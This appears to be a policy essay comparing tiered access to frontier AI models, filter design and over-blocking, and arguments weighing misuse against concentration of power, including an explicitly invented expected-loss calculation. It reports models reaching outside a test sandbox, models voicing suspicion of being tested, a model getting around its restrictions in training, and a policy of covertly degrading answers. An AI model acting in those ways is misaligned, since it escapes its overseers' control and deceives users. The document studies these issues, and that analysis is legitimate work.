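By December 2026, Anthropic had published much more about its rules for access than the government had. In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved applicants models with fewer blocks on security work, and moved Glasswing members into the programme's highest level. The table compares the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with what is public about the government's trusted partners.

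| Question | Anthropic's programme | US government's trusted partners |
|---|---|---|
| Can applicants read the criteria? | Yes | No |
| Do refused applicants get reasons? | Anthropic doesn't promise any | No published rule |
| Can they appeal? | They can apply again after seven days | The June order creates no right that a court could enforce |
| Who decides? | Anthropic, working with the US government on the highest level | The White House says companies; CNBC's sources say the White House |

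Published criteria let applicants see what they lack and let outsiders notice favouritism. For one level of access to Anthropic's models, a security-testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These criteria still favour established firms, and meeting them doesn't guarantee approval, but they are a clear improvement on lobbying. Because impostors can read the criteria too, Anthropic has good reason to rely on evidence it can check itself, such as public registries.

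The government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without revealing how it tests models. Trump's order classifies the tests but does not require secrecy about how the government and developers choose partners.

Giving reasons for each refusal would help honest applicants most. Anthropic might reasonably decline to tell a suspected front company exactly what raised suspicion, but it could give every applicant a general reason, such as weak account security or insufficient evidence of authorised work, and share the details only with a reviewer.

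An appeal has to be fast to be useful. Anthropic aims to decide applications from security-testing firms within two weeks, though it says high demand is slowing reviews. If it wrongly refuses a firm, and the firm reapplies after a week and waits another two, the mistake delays the firm by three weeks, or about 12% of a six-month head start. An appeal that took three months would use up half of it. But the same company would decide the new application, so a firm that Anthropic refused out of self-interest may gain nothing by reapplying. An outside reviewer with a two-week deadline would be better. If the government influenced the decision, it would first have to disclose that, or the reviewer wouldn't know whose reasons to examine.

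An independent allocator would go further by taking the choice away from the developer. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing, but it didn't say whether that body should choose the partners. An allocator would have no product to sell and could compare needs across industries. But it would depend on the developer for information about the model, and a single allocator for every company would be a new gatekeeper that governments and lobbyists would try to control. An allocator also couldn't have stopped the June directive, which bound Anthropic regardless of how it had chosen its customers.

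A less drastic version would let the allocator fill only some of the places, perhaps half. The developer could still fill the rest quickly, and an organisation it disliked could still get in through the allocator. The developer would need the power to block a dangerous applicant, but it should have to explain each block to the allocator.

Limits on commercial conditions are also worth having, because a developer could demand that partners buy its other products, avoid its rivals or keep quiet about its faults. By default, Anthropic lets approved organisations use the programme only for their own security. A firm that wants to use it for customers needs separate approval for each service or product, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let those customers prompt the model directly. These restrictions make sense for safety, since the firm's customers have not passed Anthropic's checks.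 However, Anthropic also sells a tool for finding flaws, so it is judging applications from competitors. It could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the decisions to staff with no sales targets and holding its own products to the same rules.

Prices can exclude people as well. Anthropic set a price for partners who had used up their free credits for Mythos Preview: $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. A search that read a billion tokens and wrote 100 million would cost $37,500, which is a small expense for Microsoft but a large one for a rural hospital. Publishing one price for everyone prevents favouritism, but small organisations also need subsidies, and somebody has to choose who gets them.

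The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September could provide some oversight. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These milestones concern model safety and internal controls, not the choice of partners. But auditors already inside a company could also check a sample of refused applications and report whether its competitors and critics had fared worse than its customers.

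## Access levels between internal use and full release

Early access for vetted partners, as in Glasswing, is one of several arrangements between keeping a model inside the company and publishing its weights. These arrangements differ in how much they help attackers, how much they speed up rivals, how much time they give testers and how much of the insiders' advantage they leave in place. Arrangements that limit misuse often preserve much of that advantage.

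Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposes that developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it only through an interface that limits harmful uses and makes the model hard to copy or alter. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a scale from models that no outsider can use, through staged release and hosted access, to models that anyone can download and inspect. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommends differential access, which gives cyber defenders stronger tools than the public gets. Developers would promote the safest tools widely, check who uses riskier ones, and restrict the most dangerous to a few approved defenders.

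### The levels compared

The table gives rough judgements for a single leading model.

| Who can use it | Misuse | Rivals' speed | Time for testing | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers only | Very little added risk | Almost no effect | No launch date to meet | Almost unchanged |
| Vetted users, with few safeguards | Low, unless an account leaks or a user lies | Small effect | Filters can wait, but tests of the model's behaviour can't | Smaller for approved users |
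| Customers of a product built on the model | Low | Small effect | Same as for vetted users | Smaller for one task |
| Everyone, with filters | Depends on the filters | Rivals can distil it and use it for research | Filters must work by launch day | Smaller for everyone, except in blocked subjects |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Highest | Largest effect | Last chance to find faults before they spread | Smallest, for those with enough chips |

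Anthropic's Claude Security is built on a restricted model, Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that any company with an enterprise account can use it to scan its own code for flaws, watch for changes and track repairs, even if the company hasn't passed the checks for using Mythos directly. Customers get a list of flaws, but not the help with exploiting them that vetted users can get from Mythos. An attacker with a corporate account could still try to scan somebody else's code.

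Vetting users can replace some filters against misuse, but it doesn't stop a model from misbehaving for an honest user. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners received in June, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them. Most scenarios had no other solution, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox in only 3.1% of the scenarios. But the 5.2 models also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes the improvement harder to trust.

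### One model in two versions

Anthropic first released a model under two names on 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small group. It did the same with version 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. The public got Fable 5 nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for partners only.

Most of the difference between the two versions comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and answer and pass requests on blocked subjects to an older Opus model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they also check the files and search results that the model reads, so a web page can trigger a block that the user did nothing to cause.

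Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only the requests in the margin, and needs a better trick to reach anything dangerous.

Anthropic says this happened in June, when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine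 programming.

Developers can partly make up for limited testing time by blocking more requests than necessary. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and narrowed the filter afterwards. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But even a broad filter needs testing. Before launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in what Anthropic describes as a brief initial testing window, which suggests that more time would have been useful to the institute.

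The filters also affect competition. Besides attempts at distillation, Fable 5 and 5.1 block a narrow set of AI-development tasks, such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many machines. *Behold Mythos!*, a commentary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the split into two versions reasonable but objects to this restriction, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to build competing programs. The comparison leaves out the risk that a rival builds an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Still, a filter that slows rivals also protects Anthropic's lead, so anyone who worries mainly about concentrated power has reason to want it as narrow as possible.

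The list of blocked subjects does not include political strategy, persuasion or business planning. An opposition party can therefore do most of its planning with the same released model the government uses, which is close to what Forethought wanted for strategic capabilities. In this respect, Fable does more to counter concentrated power than a programme limited to security companies.

The filters make the models slightly less capable for ordinary users, even when they do nothing risky. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic put the loss for Fable 5.1 at 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a programming test, on tasks unrelated to hacking. For version 5.2, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a related test of scientific work. Because the tests differ, the smaller gap doesn't show that the filters have improved.

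### How often the filters block honest users

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, but most of the blocked users probably meant no harm. Suppose the filters trigger in 5% of sessions, or 50 in every 1,000, and one session in 1,000 involves someone who means harm. Even if the filters catch every such person, 49 of every 50 sessions they interrupt are innocent.

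The average also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks were spread among users. A biologist would have seen them constantly, while an accountant might never have seen one. In June an outside tester, seconds0, gave Fable 5 a set of 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5 blocked none of the questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. With so few questions, the surprising difference between the two biology subjects may be due to chance. The tester also chose subjects likely to trigger blocks, so the 36% rate doesn't indicate how often a typical user was blocked. Still, the filter was clearly far too broad if it blocked all 15 high-school biology questions.

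Anthropic has since reported that in August it cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in its own tests, mainly by letting through health and school questions. It also reported that biology blocks fell by another 40% and security blocks by 60% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. If 5.1 started from the August level, Fable 5.2 blocks about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch (0.15 × 0.6). Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures.

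False-positive rates don't measure everything that honest users lose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 defines a false positive as blocking a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic intends to block virology and the design of new molecules because both could help someone make a weapon, so it counts blocking a vaccine researcher as a success. A classifier could therefore have no false positives and still make the model useless to most professional biologists.

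Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development filters block before the model answers, including those blocked by mistake, to discourage people from probing the filters. It says these filters had its lowest false-positive rates as of September. It does not charge for security requests that it blocks at the same point. Users can report mistaken blocks, which Anthropic says helps it narrow the filters.

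Developers could publish more useful figures by reporting, for each field, the share of verified professionals' requests that they block. They can already identify many of these professionals through their verification programmes. With these figures, a hospital laboratory could judge whether the public version was worth buying, and outsiders could see whether a filter was improving for the people who needed the model.

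### OpenAI's Daybreak levels

OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security work has more levels. Anyone can use the company's general models with standard safeguards. Approved defenders can get Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for tasks such as writing exploits and testing systems by trying to break into them.

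Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's training still makes it refuse many requests. Red offers GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. In OpenAI's tests with advanced requests, such as ways to get around a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters and 2.0% through Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95%. Of the four versions OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6 Cyber helped with a request for a tool to bypass the password protection on a Mac and decrypt the browser's cookies. A security tester might need that tool to check a client's defences, but a thief could also use it.

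Approval also lifts fewer restrictions on stronger models. OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol for Blue users, but the more capable Astra and both GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. According to TecAdmin, OpenAI says those safeguards restrict some legitimate security research. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval on top of Red. When OpenAI launched that model on 5 November, it said it would extend access to all Red customers over the coming weeks, according to CNA.

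An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid account, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI turns off passwords and text-message codes for these accounts, so a stolen password doesn't give access. Individuals can't apply for Red, which excludes most independent researchers from the best tools, however skilled they are, and leaves more of the advantage with established companies.

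OpenAI also lets approved users test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and bars them from reselling their access or building it into a product for customers. A separate partner programme lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and Accenture do that, Axios reports. Customers can't train GPT-5.6 Cyber further, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, so they can't remove its remaining refusals that way. Reduced refusals are off by default, and an organisation can enable them for particular people or projects, which limits how many employees could misuse them.

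These controls protect better against theft than against customers who lie about their work. A security key can't show whether a client asked for a test. OpenAI relies on monitoring and signed statements for that, and the statements mainly make it easier to punish someone afterwards. OpenAI also encourages Daybreak customers to run Codex, its programming tool, in a mode where an automatic reviewer checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. This could stop an agent from deleting files by mistake, but a malicious customer can choose another mode.

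A developer can revoke access for some users and not others only if it knows enough about them. OpenAI told individual Daybreak users to set up their security keys by 1 October 2026 or lose access, a rule it could apply account by account. In June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it had to shut out everyone. More detailed identity checks would have let its American customers keep access, but they would also make it easier for a government to exclude particular groups.

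### GPT-Rosalind and approved biologists

OpenAI took a similar approach on 16 April 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a model for biotechnology and the life sciences. It was much better than OpenAI's public models at designing experiments and at tasks in chemistry and biology, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, which summarised a TIME article. At first, OpenAI offered it only to "qualified customers" with strict internal controls against misuse. A spokesperson said this gave verified users more capable systems sooner, but the company did not explain why this particular model needed restrictions.

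Biologists had reason to want such a programme, because many chatbots refuse to say which mutations make the COVID virus spread more easily. James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity policy at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, called such refusals frustrating but right. He also thinks developers can judge hacking models more easily than biology models, by checking whether they can break into existing systems. Biological research takes many steps and much more time, so it is less clear whether releasing GPT-Rosalind to everyone would have led to harm.

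Vetting is also harder in biology than it sounds. An established American university or drug company can easily show that it does real research, but Steph Batalis of CSET warns that developers will find it harder to judge who is a legitimate researcher outside American institutions. A laboratory in Nairobi studying a local outbreak could need the model more than a large drug company does, yet have less of the paperwork that a reviewer in San Francisco recognises. If approved laboratories work several times as fast as the others, these decisions will also influence which diseases get attention.

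Anthropic planned its own biology programme in June around a version of Fable 5 that removed the biology and chemistry filters but kept the security filters. This is a sensible design because biology researchers rarely need help with hacking, and anyone who stole an account would get help only with biology. A single "trusted" status that removed every filter would be simpler to run but would make each stolen account more dangerous.

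### Using the time before a capability spreads

Restrictions like these delay the spread of a capability, and people disagree about how to use the delay. Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that trying to keep a capability out of the wrong hands permanently won't work. Once one company has developed the capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, and a lasting ban would require increasingly intrusive control over who may own and use computers. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments and companies to use it to prepare defences.

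In biology, the time between a restricted release and a downloadable equivalent could be short. Epoch AI has estimated that downloadable models lag the best closed models by three to seven months, Vesti.bg reports. Counted from April, that would have put a downloadable equivalent of GPT-Rosalind between mid-July and mid-November 2026, though a general lag is a poor guide to a specialised model. A company that sells DNA could use those months to test its screening against dangerous orders disguised by the restricted model, and fix the gaps before anyone else can try the same thing.

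Toner's proposal treats restricted access as time to prepare for a capability's spread, not just as a way to limit who has it. Rather than give the model to a few reliable customers and wait, the developer should choose the people whose work would reduce the harm most, and tell everyone else roughly when to expect the capability to spread. It should also start giving access early. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing Glasswing. If competitors were six months behind when that period began, defenders lost almost a quarter of their time to prepare.

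A buffer before wider release addresses the risks from hacking and pathogens much better than the risk of concentrated power. A long buffer gives defenders more time to repair software, but it gives insiders the same extra time with abilities nobody else has. Extra months do little to protect people against a superior political strategist, so developers should share strategic abilities sooner than hacking abilities, even when both come from the same model. Fable's filters show that this is possible, since they block some subjects and leave others open.

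### What outsiders still lack

None of these levels guarantees that outsiders get the model the developer uses for AI research. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.2's AI-research skills during training, and says they are roughly on par with those of the older Opus 5.5. These limits apply even to customers who pass every check. Anthropic's staff meanwhile had the newer Model 4, although thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in capability.

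A verification programme for AI research could reduce this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI vet people for security and biology work, and Anthropic could also vet safety researchers who need help with training code. But Mythos has the same limits as Fable in this area, so Anthropic would have to give these researchers a different version. It would also have to trust them not to pass what they learned to a rival, and that may be harder to verify than whether they are planning an attack.

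Computing power is the other obstacle. Solaiman and colleagues' distinction between release and access applies to hosted models as well, because permission to use a model is little use to someone who can't pay for it. At the standard price of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, $40 per million output tokens, an AI agent writing 50 tokens a second around the clock would cost about $173 a day, or $63,000 a year, before any charge for input. A research group that spent $1 million a year could run about 16 such agents. Running 10,000 would cost $630 million a year. The developer can run that many for the cost of its chips and electricity, plus whatever it could have earned by selling the capacity.

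Paying customers can't always get the access they want, because the developer decides how to divide scarce computing power and can limit customers' use without cutting its own researchers' share. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic included it in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge extra after that until it had enough computing power. In the first week after the model returned in July, many subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it.

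Developers could reserve some capacity for outside safety researchers, just as some already give partners free credits. Solaiman and colleagues note that free credits help poorly funded researchers but that malicious users can exploit them too, so the credits should go to people the developer has already vetted. Anthropic has promised the US government a "significant" amount of computing power for testing and research without saying how much. Such promises would be more informative if companies stated them as a share of their internal use, because a fixed number of credits becomes a smaller share as the company grows.

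## Attempts to weigh misuse and race risks against concentrated power

Nobody has found a common scale for comparing a cyberattack, a pandemic and a coup, so people who weigh the dangers of sharing powerful AI against the dangers of restricting access to it mostly argue from the danger they consider worst. Some would restrict access first and deal with concentrated power later, others would deal with concentrated power first, and a few say there is no need to choose.

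### Restriction first

The best-known argument for restriction comes from Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would have had both the motive and the means.

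His hypothesis is that technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless states become far better at stopping individuals and at cooperating with each other. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

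Keeping a technology from most of the people who would abuse it might help surprisingly little. Suppose civilisation could survive some unknown number of attackers, and that number is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 powers of ten out of five, so it would lower the chance of devastation by about 6 percentage points. Bostrom reasons in the same way and suggests a reduction of 5% or 10%.

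Screening works better in the first few years of a new technology, when only specialists can use it. Vetted access is close to this situation. Lasting protection might require watching everybody. Bostrom imagines a device worn around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for signs of an attack. It would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output in total.

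Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Intrusive policing could also radicalise some of the people it is supposed to stop. He does not say whether the protection would be worth these dangers. His paper therefore gives a reason for restriction, which is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is, but it doesn't show that restriction is better overall. Some of the technologies he calls black balls also tempt powerful states to strike first, and keeping those technologies from the public would not reduce that danger.

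A later doctrine, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, combines restricted access to AI with a way to counter concentrated power. If a state tried aggressively to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by hacking it or, in an extreme case, attacking its data centres. States would also keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The threat of sabotage might stop one country from dominating the rest, but it would do much less to protect citizens whose own government, or a company allied with it, used AI against them.

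### Openness first

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) opposes proposals to license the development of powerful models. Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a general-purpose computer, cannot be made impossible to misuse, so a regulator who insists on safety must keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. People with full access would then have a much stronger tool than everyone else, and could use it to build better ones faster. Anyone else who wants power would have a reason to steal the weights, or to get a job at the company or the agency that licenses it. Howard fears that the rich and the unscrupulous would end up with the technology, while the people who might defend society against them would lack it.

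Howard would instead regulate risky uses, secure places such as chemical laboratories, and make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also argues that fully enforcing limits on training would mean policing people's personal computers. Bostrom likewise expects complete control to require intrusive surveillance, but he thinks that surveillance might be justified, while Howard takes it as a reason not to attempt complete control.

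Parts of Howard's essay are out of date. He put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which thousands of companies could have paid, but a frontier model now costs billions. Restrictions are therefore easier to enforce than he expected, though his worry about a few companies controlling the frontier has become more serious. He also claimed that a model can do no harm until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful, but OpenAI's research model that got around its restrictions in September 2026 was still in training.

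In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski makes a milder case. He accepts that advanced AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but thinks safety comes from correcting errors, which requires many capable people who can challenge each other's work. He gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers to users who seemed to be training competing models, which Anthropic reversed after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision. He wants a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where independent scientists can work with state-of-the-art models and large amounts of computing power, but he doesn't want openness at all costs.

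Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, goes much further in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to security, where one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, while universal access would let everyone strengthen their systems. He calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety".

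Meta's plans are less absolute. Zuckerberg wants law enforcement and the military to have more computing power than criminals, and expects they will sometimes have better models too. He suggests that developers give governments unfinished versions of new models so that security work can start early. Meta's independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). So even under his approach, someone must decide who gets the better model and when a release is safe enough.

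In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replies that nothing guarantees a stable balance. Nuclear strategists struggled to find one with two main players, and Zuckerberg's proposal would involve 8.3 billion. Even if defenders won in the end, the period before then could be very destructive. Wroe has a good point about the numbers. If each of 8.3 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be over 99.9%. Zuckerberg would answer that widespread defence lowers each attacker's chance of success. That may be true of hacking once people have repaired their systems, but not on the day of release.

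Platformer instead objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has AI and leaves out whether anyone can control it. A balance of power between people does not help much if none of them can control the AI systems.

### Accepting some misuse

A more moderate position is to accept a limited risk of misuse in return for keeping power dispersed. In biology, governments would start by monitoring the physical steps of an attack. Making a pathogen may require made-to-order DNA, special equipment and controlled materials, which governments can watch for whether or not the attacker's AI model is public. Defenders would get a dangerous new model first, and everyone else would eventually get it. Publishing the weights would require stronger evidence of safety than selling hosted access.

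Watching suppliers gives the authorities time to intervene only if a dangerous process takes weeks and requires unusual purchases. If anyone can carry it out in a day with ordinary materials, something like Bostrom's surveillance may be the only protection left. Physical obstacles will probably still matter in biology for the next few years, but nobody knows how long they will last.

An official who publicly said that some risk of a man-made pandemic was worth accepting to prevent centralisation would sound reckless, even if centralisation carried a greater risk. Governments will probably intervene anyway, so it matters whether they do so under clear rules. After the US government reversed its June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile and argued that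 it undercut safety worldwide.

### Rejecting the choice

Asawa and Gonzalez think a society that has to choose between unrestricted open weights and trust in a few companies has already failed. They point to older arrangements that fall between secrecy and full disclosure. A patent gives an inventor temporary protection in return for publishing how the invention works. A private company can develop a vaccine, but regulators and outside researchers help decide whether it is safe. For AI, they suggest letting trusted researchers examine a model's inner workings under rules that its developer does not control.

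The two camps distrust each other because the companies know most about the dangers of their models but would profit from rules that kept competitors out. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. The companies could still be right about the danger, but outsiders need someone other than the companies to check their claims.

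Amodei says he doesn't want a ban on open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he wants tighter controls on chips for authoritarian governments, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The proposal is harder to dismiss as an attack on rivals because the tests would bind Anthropic too, though a large company can afford tests more easily than a small one.

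Wroe likewise argues that the real alternative to unrestricted access is regulation by accountable, elected governments, rather than control by one government and a couple of companies. That fairly describes what most advocates of restriction want, but it is less reassuring as a prediction, because governments have so far influenced access without published criteria, and an elected government can also abuse a powerful model. Asawa and Gonzalez's institutions would help, but most of them don't exist yet, although the models already do. Until they exist, companies and governments have to decide how many outsiders to give access to.

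### A calculation with invented numbers

A small calculation can show what that decision depends on. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a company shares its best AI model with n outsiders. Each has a chance p of misusing or leaking it, and a chance k of stopping insiders who try to seize power, perhaps by exposing them or by using the same model to resist them. If no outsider stops them, the insiders have a 5% chance of succeeding. Count the harm from misuse as 1 and the harm from a successful power grab as 10. The expected loss is

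L(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n + 0.5 × (1 − k)^n

Here 1 − (1 − p)^n is the chance that at least one outsider misuses or leaks the model. The 0.5 is the 5% chance of a power grab multiplied by its harm of 10, and (1 − k)^n is the chance that no outsider stops it.

| Chance of misuse (p) | Chance of acting as a check (k) | Best number of outsiders | Loss with none | Loss with the best number | Loss with 50 |
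|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 11 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 20% | 5 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 1% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With p at 1% and k at 20%, the first outsider adds 0.01 to the expected harm from misuse and removes 0.10 from the expected harm of a power grab. Each further outsider removes less, because others may already have stopped the insiders. The twelfth removes slightly less than they add, so the best number is 11. The company would still do better sharing with as many as 68 outsiders than with nobody, which gives an expected loss of 0.50. If p is 5%, that limit falls to 12.

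The first outsider reduces the loss only if 0.5 × k is greater than p. When k is 1%, p must be below 0.5%, which is why the best number in the last row is zero. But if better safeguards cut p to 0.1%, the best number rises to 178. So two people who agree that the average outsider is a very weak check can still disagree about whether to share a model with nobody or with 178 organisations.

### What the formula leaves out

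The formula assumes that outsiders succeed or fail independently, but a developer that hosts the model can cut them all off at once. Suppose insiders planning a coup would succeed in doing this half the time. With p at 1% and k at 20%, the best number of outsiders falls from 11 to 8, and the resulting loss rises from 0.15 to 0.37. Giving partners the weights would prevent the cut-off but make leaks more likely. If that raised p to 5%, the loss would be at least 0.39. Hosting the model and sharing the weights are almost equally bad on these figures, but the comparison understates the risk of sharing weights, because it counts a leaked copy as a single event when thousands of people might misuse it.

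Outsiders also differ in how much protection and risk they add. Five careful evaluators, each with a 20% chance of stopping a power grab and only a 0.1% chance of a leak, would reduce the loss to 0.17, nearly as low as with the 11 ordinary outsiders in the table. Adding someone with a 1% chance of stopping a power grab and a 1% chance of a leak would then increase the loss. So a company should choose outsiders for the protection they add, and stop when the remaining candidates would add more risk than protection. A bank that uses the model to scan its own code, for example, may be an excellent customer but provide almost no check on the developer's executives.

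The bank may still deserve access, because the formula leaves out the benefits of using the model. If an outsider's repairs prevent at least as much harm as its access is likely to cause, giving it access reduces the total loss even if it has no chance of stopping a coup. Many organisations could pass this test early on, but fewer would once the most important software was safe.

Accounting for races between developers could raise or lower the best number of outsiders to give access. If each outsider also had a 1% chance of setting off a race that did as much harm as a misuse event, the total risk per outsider would be about 2%, and the best number would fall from 11 to 8. But sharing might prevent some of that harm if it made rivals less afraid of a secret lead.

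Finally, a single expected-loss figure doesn't distinguish mistakes a company can correct from those it can't. If the company starts with five outsiders and finds them trustworthy, it can add six more. It can't take back weights it has shared, so it should start with fewer outsiders than the number that looks best. Excessive caution can also become permanent, because a group that gains power while everyone else waits may never let the others in.

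### Where people disagree

Some of the dispute is about p. Advocates of restriction expect misuse to rise with the number of holders, while Howard thinks determined people will get the model anyway. To include his argument in the calculation, suppose there is a 50% chance of a leak even if the company shares with nobody. Each outsider then adds less harm, because half the time the model has already leaked, and the best number rises from 11 to 15. So leaks from inside the company are a reason to share more, but not without limit. Better records of breaches and misuse could narrow this disagreement.

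Evidence about k is much scarcer. Zuckerberg assumes that people with the same tools will keep each other in check, and Konwinski assumes that independent scientists will find mistakes. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) points out that even when anyone can download a model, a few companies own most of the advanced chips and data centres needed to use it at scale. A citizen with a copy might therefore have a k of almost zero, as might an evaluator who could see everything but had no right to warn anybody. Someone who doubts that access alone disperses power should therefore ask for computing power, publication rights and legal protection as well.

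People also disagree about how likely and how severe a power grab would be. The formula uses only the product of the two, so making a power grab ten times less likely has the same effect as making it ten times less harmful. With p at 1% and k at 20%, either change would remove the benefit of sharing, because adding the first outsider would leave the loss unchanged. Making a power grab 100 times as bad as a misuse event, instead of ten times, doubles the best number of outsiders to 22, while lowering k from 20% to 1% reduces it to zero. People who argue mainly about how terrible a dictatorship would be may be neglecting the more important question of whether outsiders could prevent it.

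Other differences are about values, so evidence about p or k would not settle them. Two people could agree that a dictatorship would last 50 years and a pandemic would kill ten million people, and still disagree about which is worse. One may care mostly about deaths, and the other about whether people can still choose their rulers and correct mistakes. Some would accept a higher average loss to avoid a small chance of the worst outcome. Howard also seems to think that concentrating power wrongs the people it excludes even if nobody stages a coup. On that view, part of the loss from secrecy is certain, and a calculation that counts only the 5% chance of disaster leaves it out.

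### Hacking, biology and AI research

The answer can vary between abilities of the same model. The case for wide hosted access is strongest for hacking, because outsiders can use the model to repair the flaws that attackers would exploit. Most attacks also do limited damage, and victims can often recover. Zuckerberg notes that Hugging Face and other companies used freely available models to fix flaws after security incidents. This supports giving defenders early access, then letting many more people use the model once defenders have repaired the most important systems. It doesn't support publishing the weights of a new hacking model on the first day, when most of those systems are still vulnerable.

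Biology is almost the opposite case. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether this is true. A virologist with such a model also has little chance of stopping a coup. If k is 1% and a misuse event would be as bad as a power grab, adding even the first outsider as a check is worthwhile only if p is below 0.05%. The reason to share a biology model is therefore its medical value, and a company can get much of that value by giving the model only to approved laboratories.

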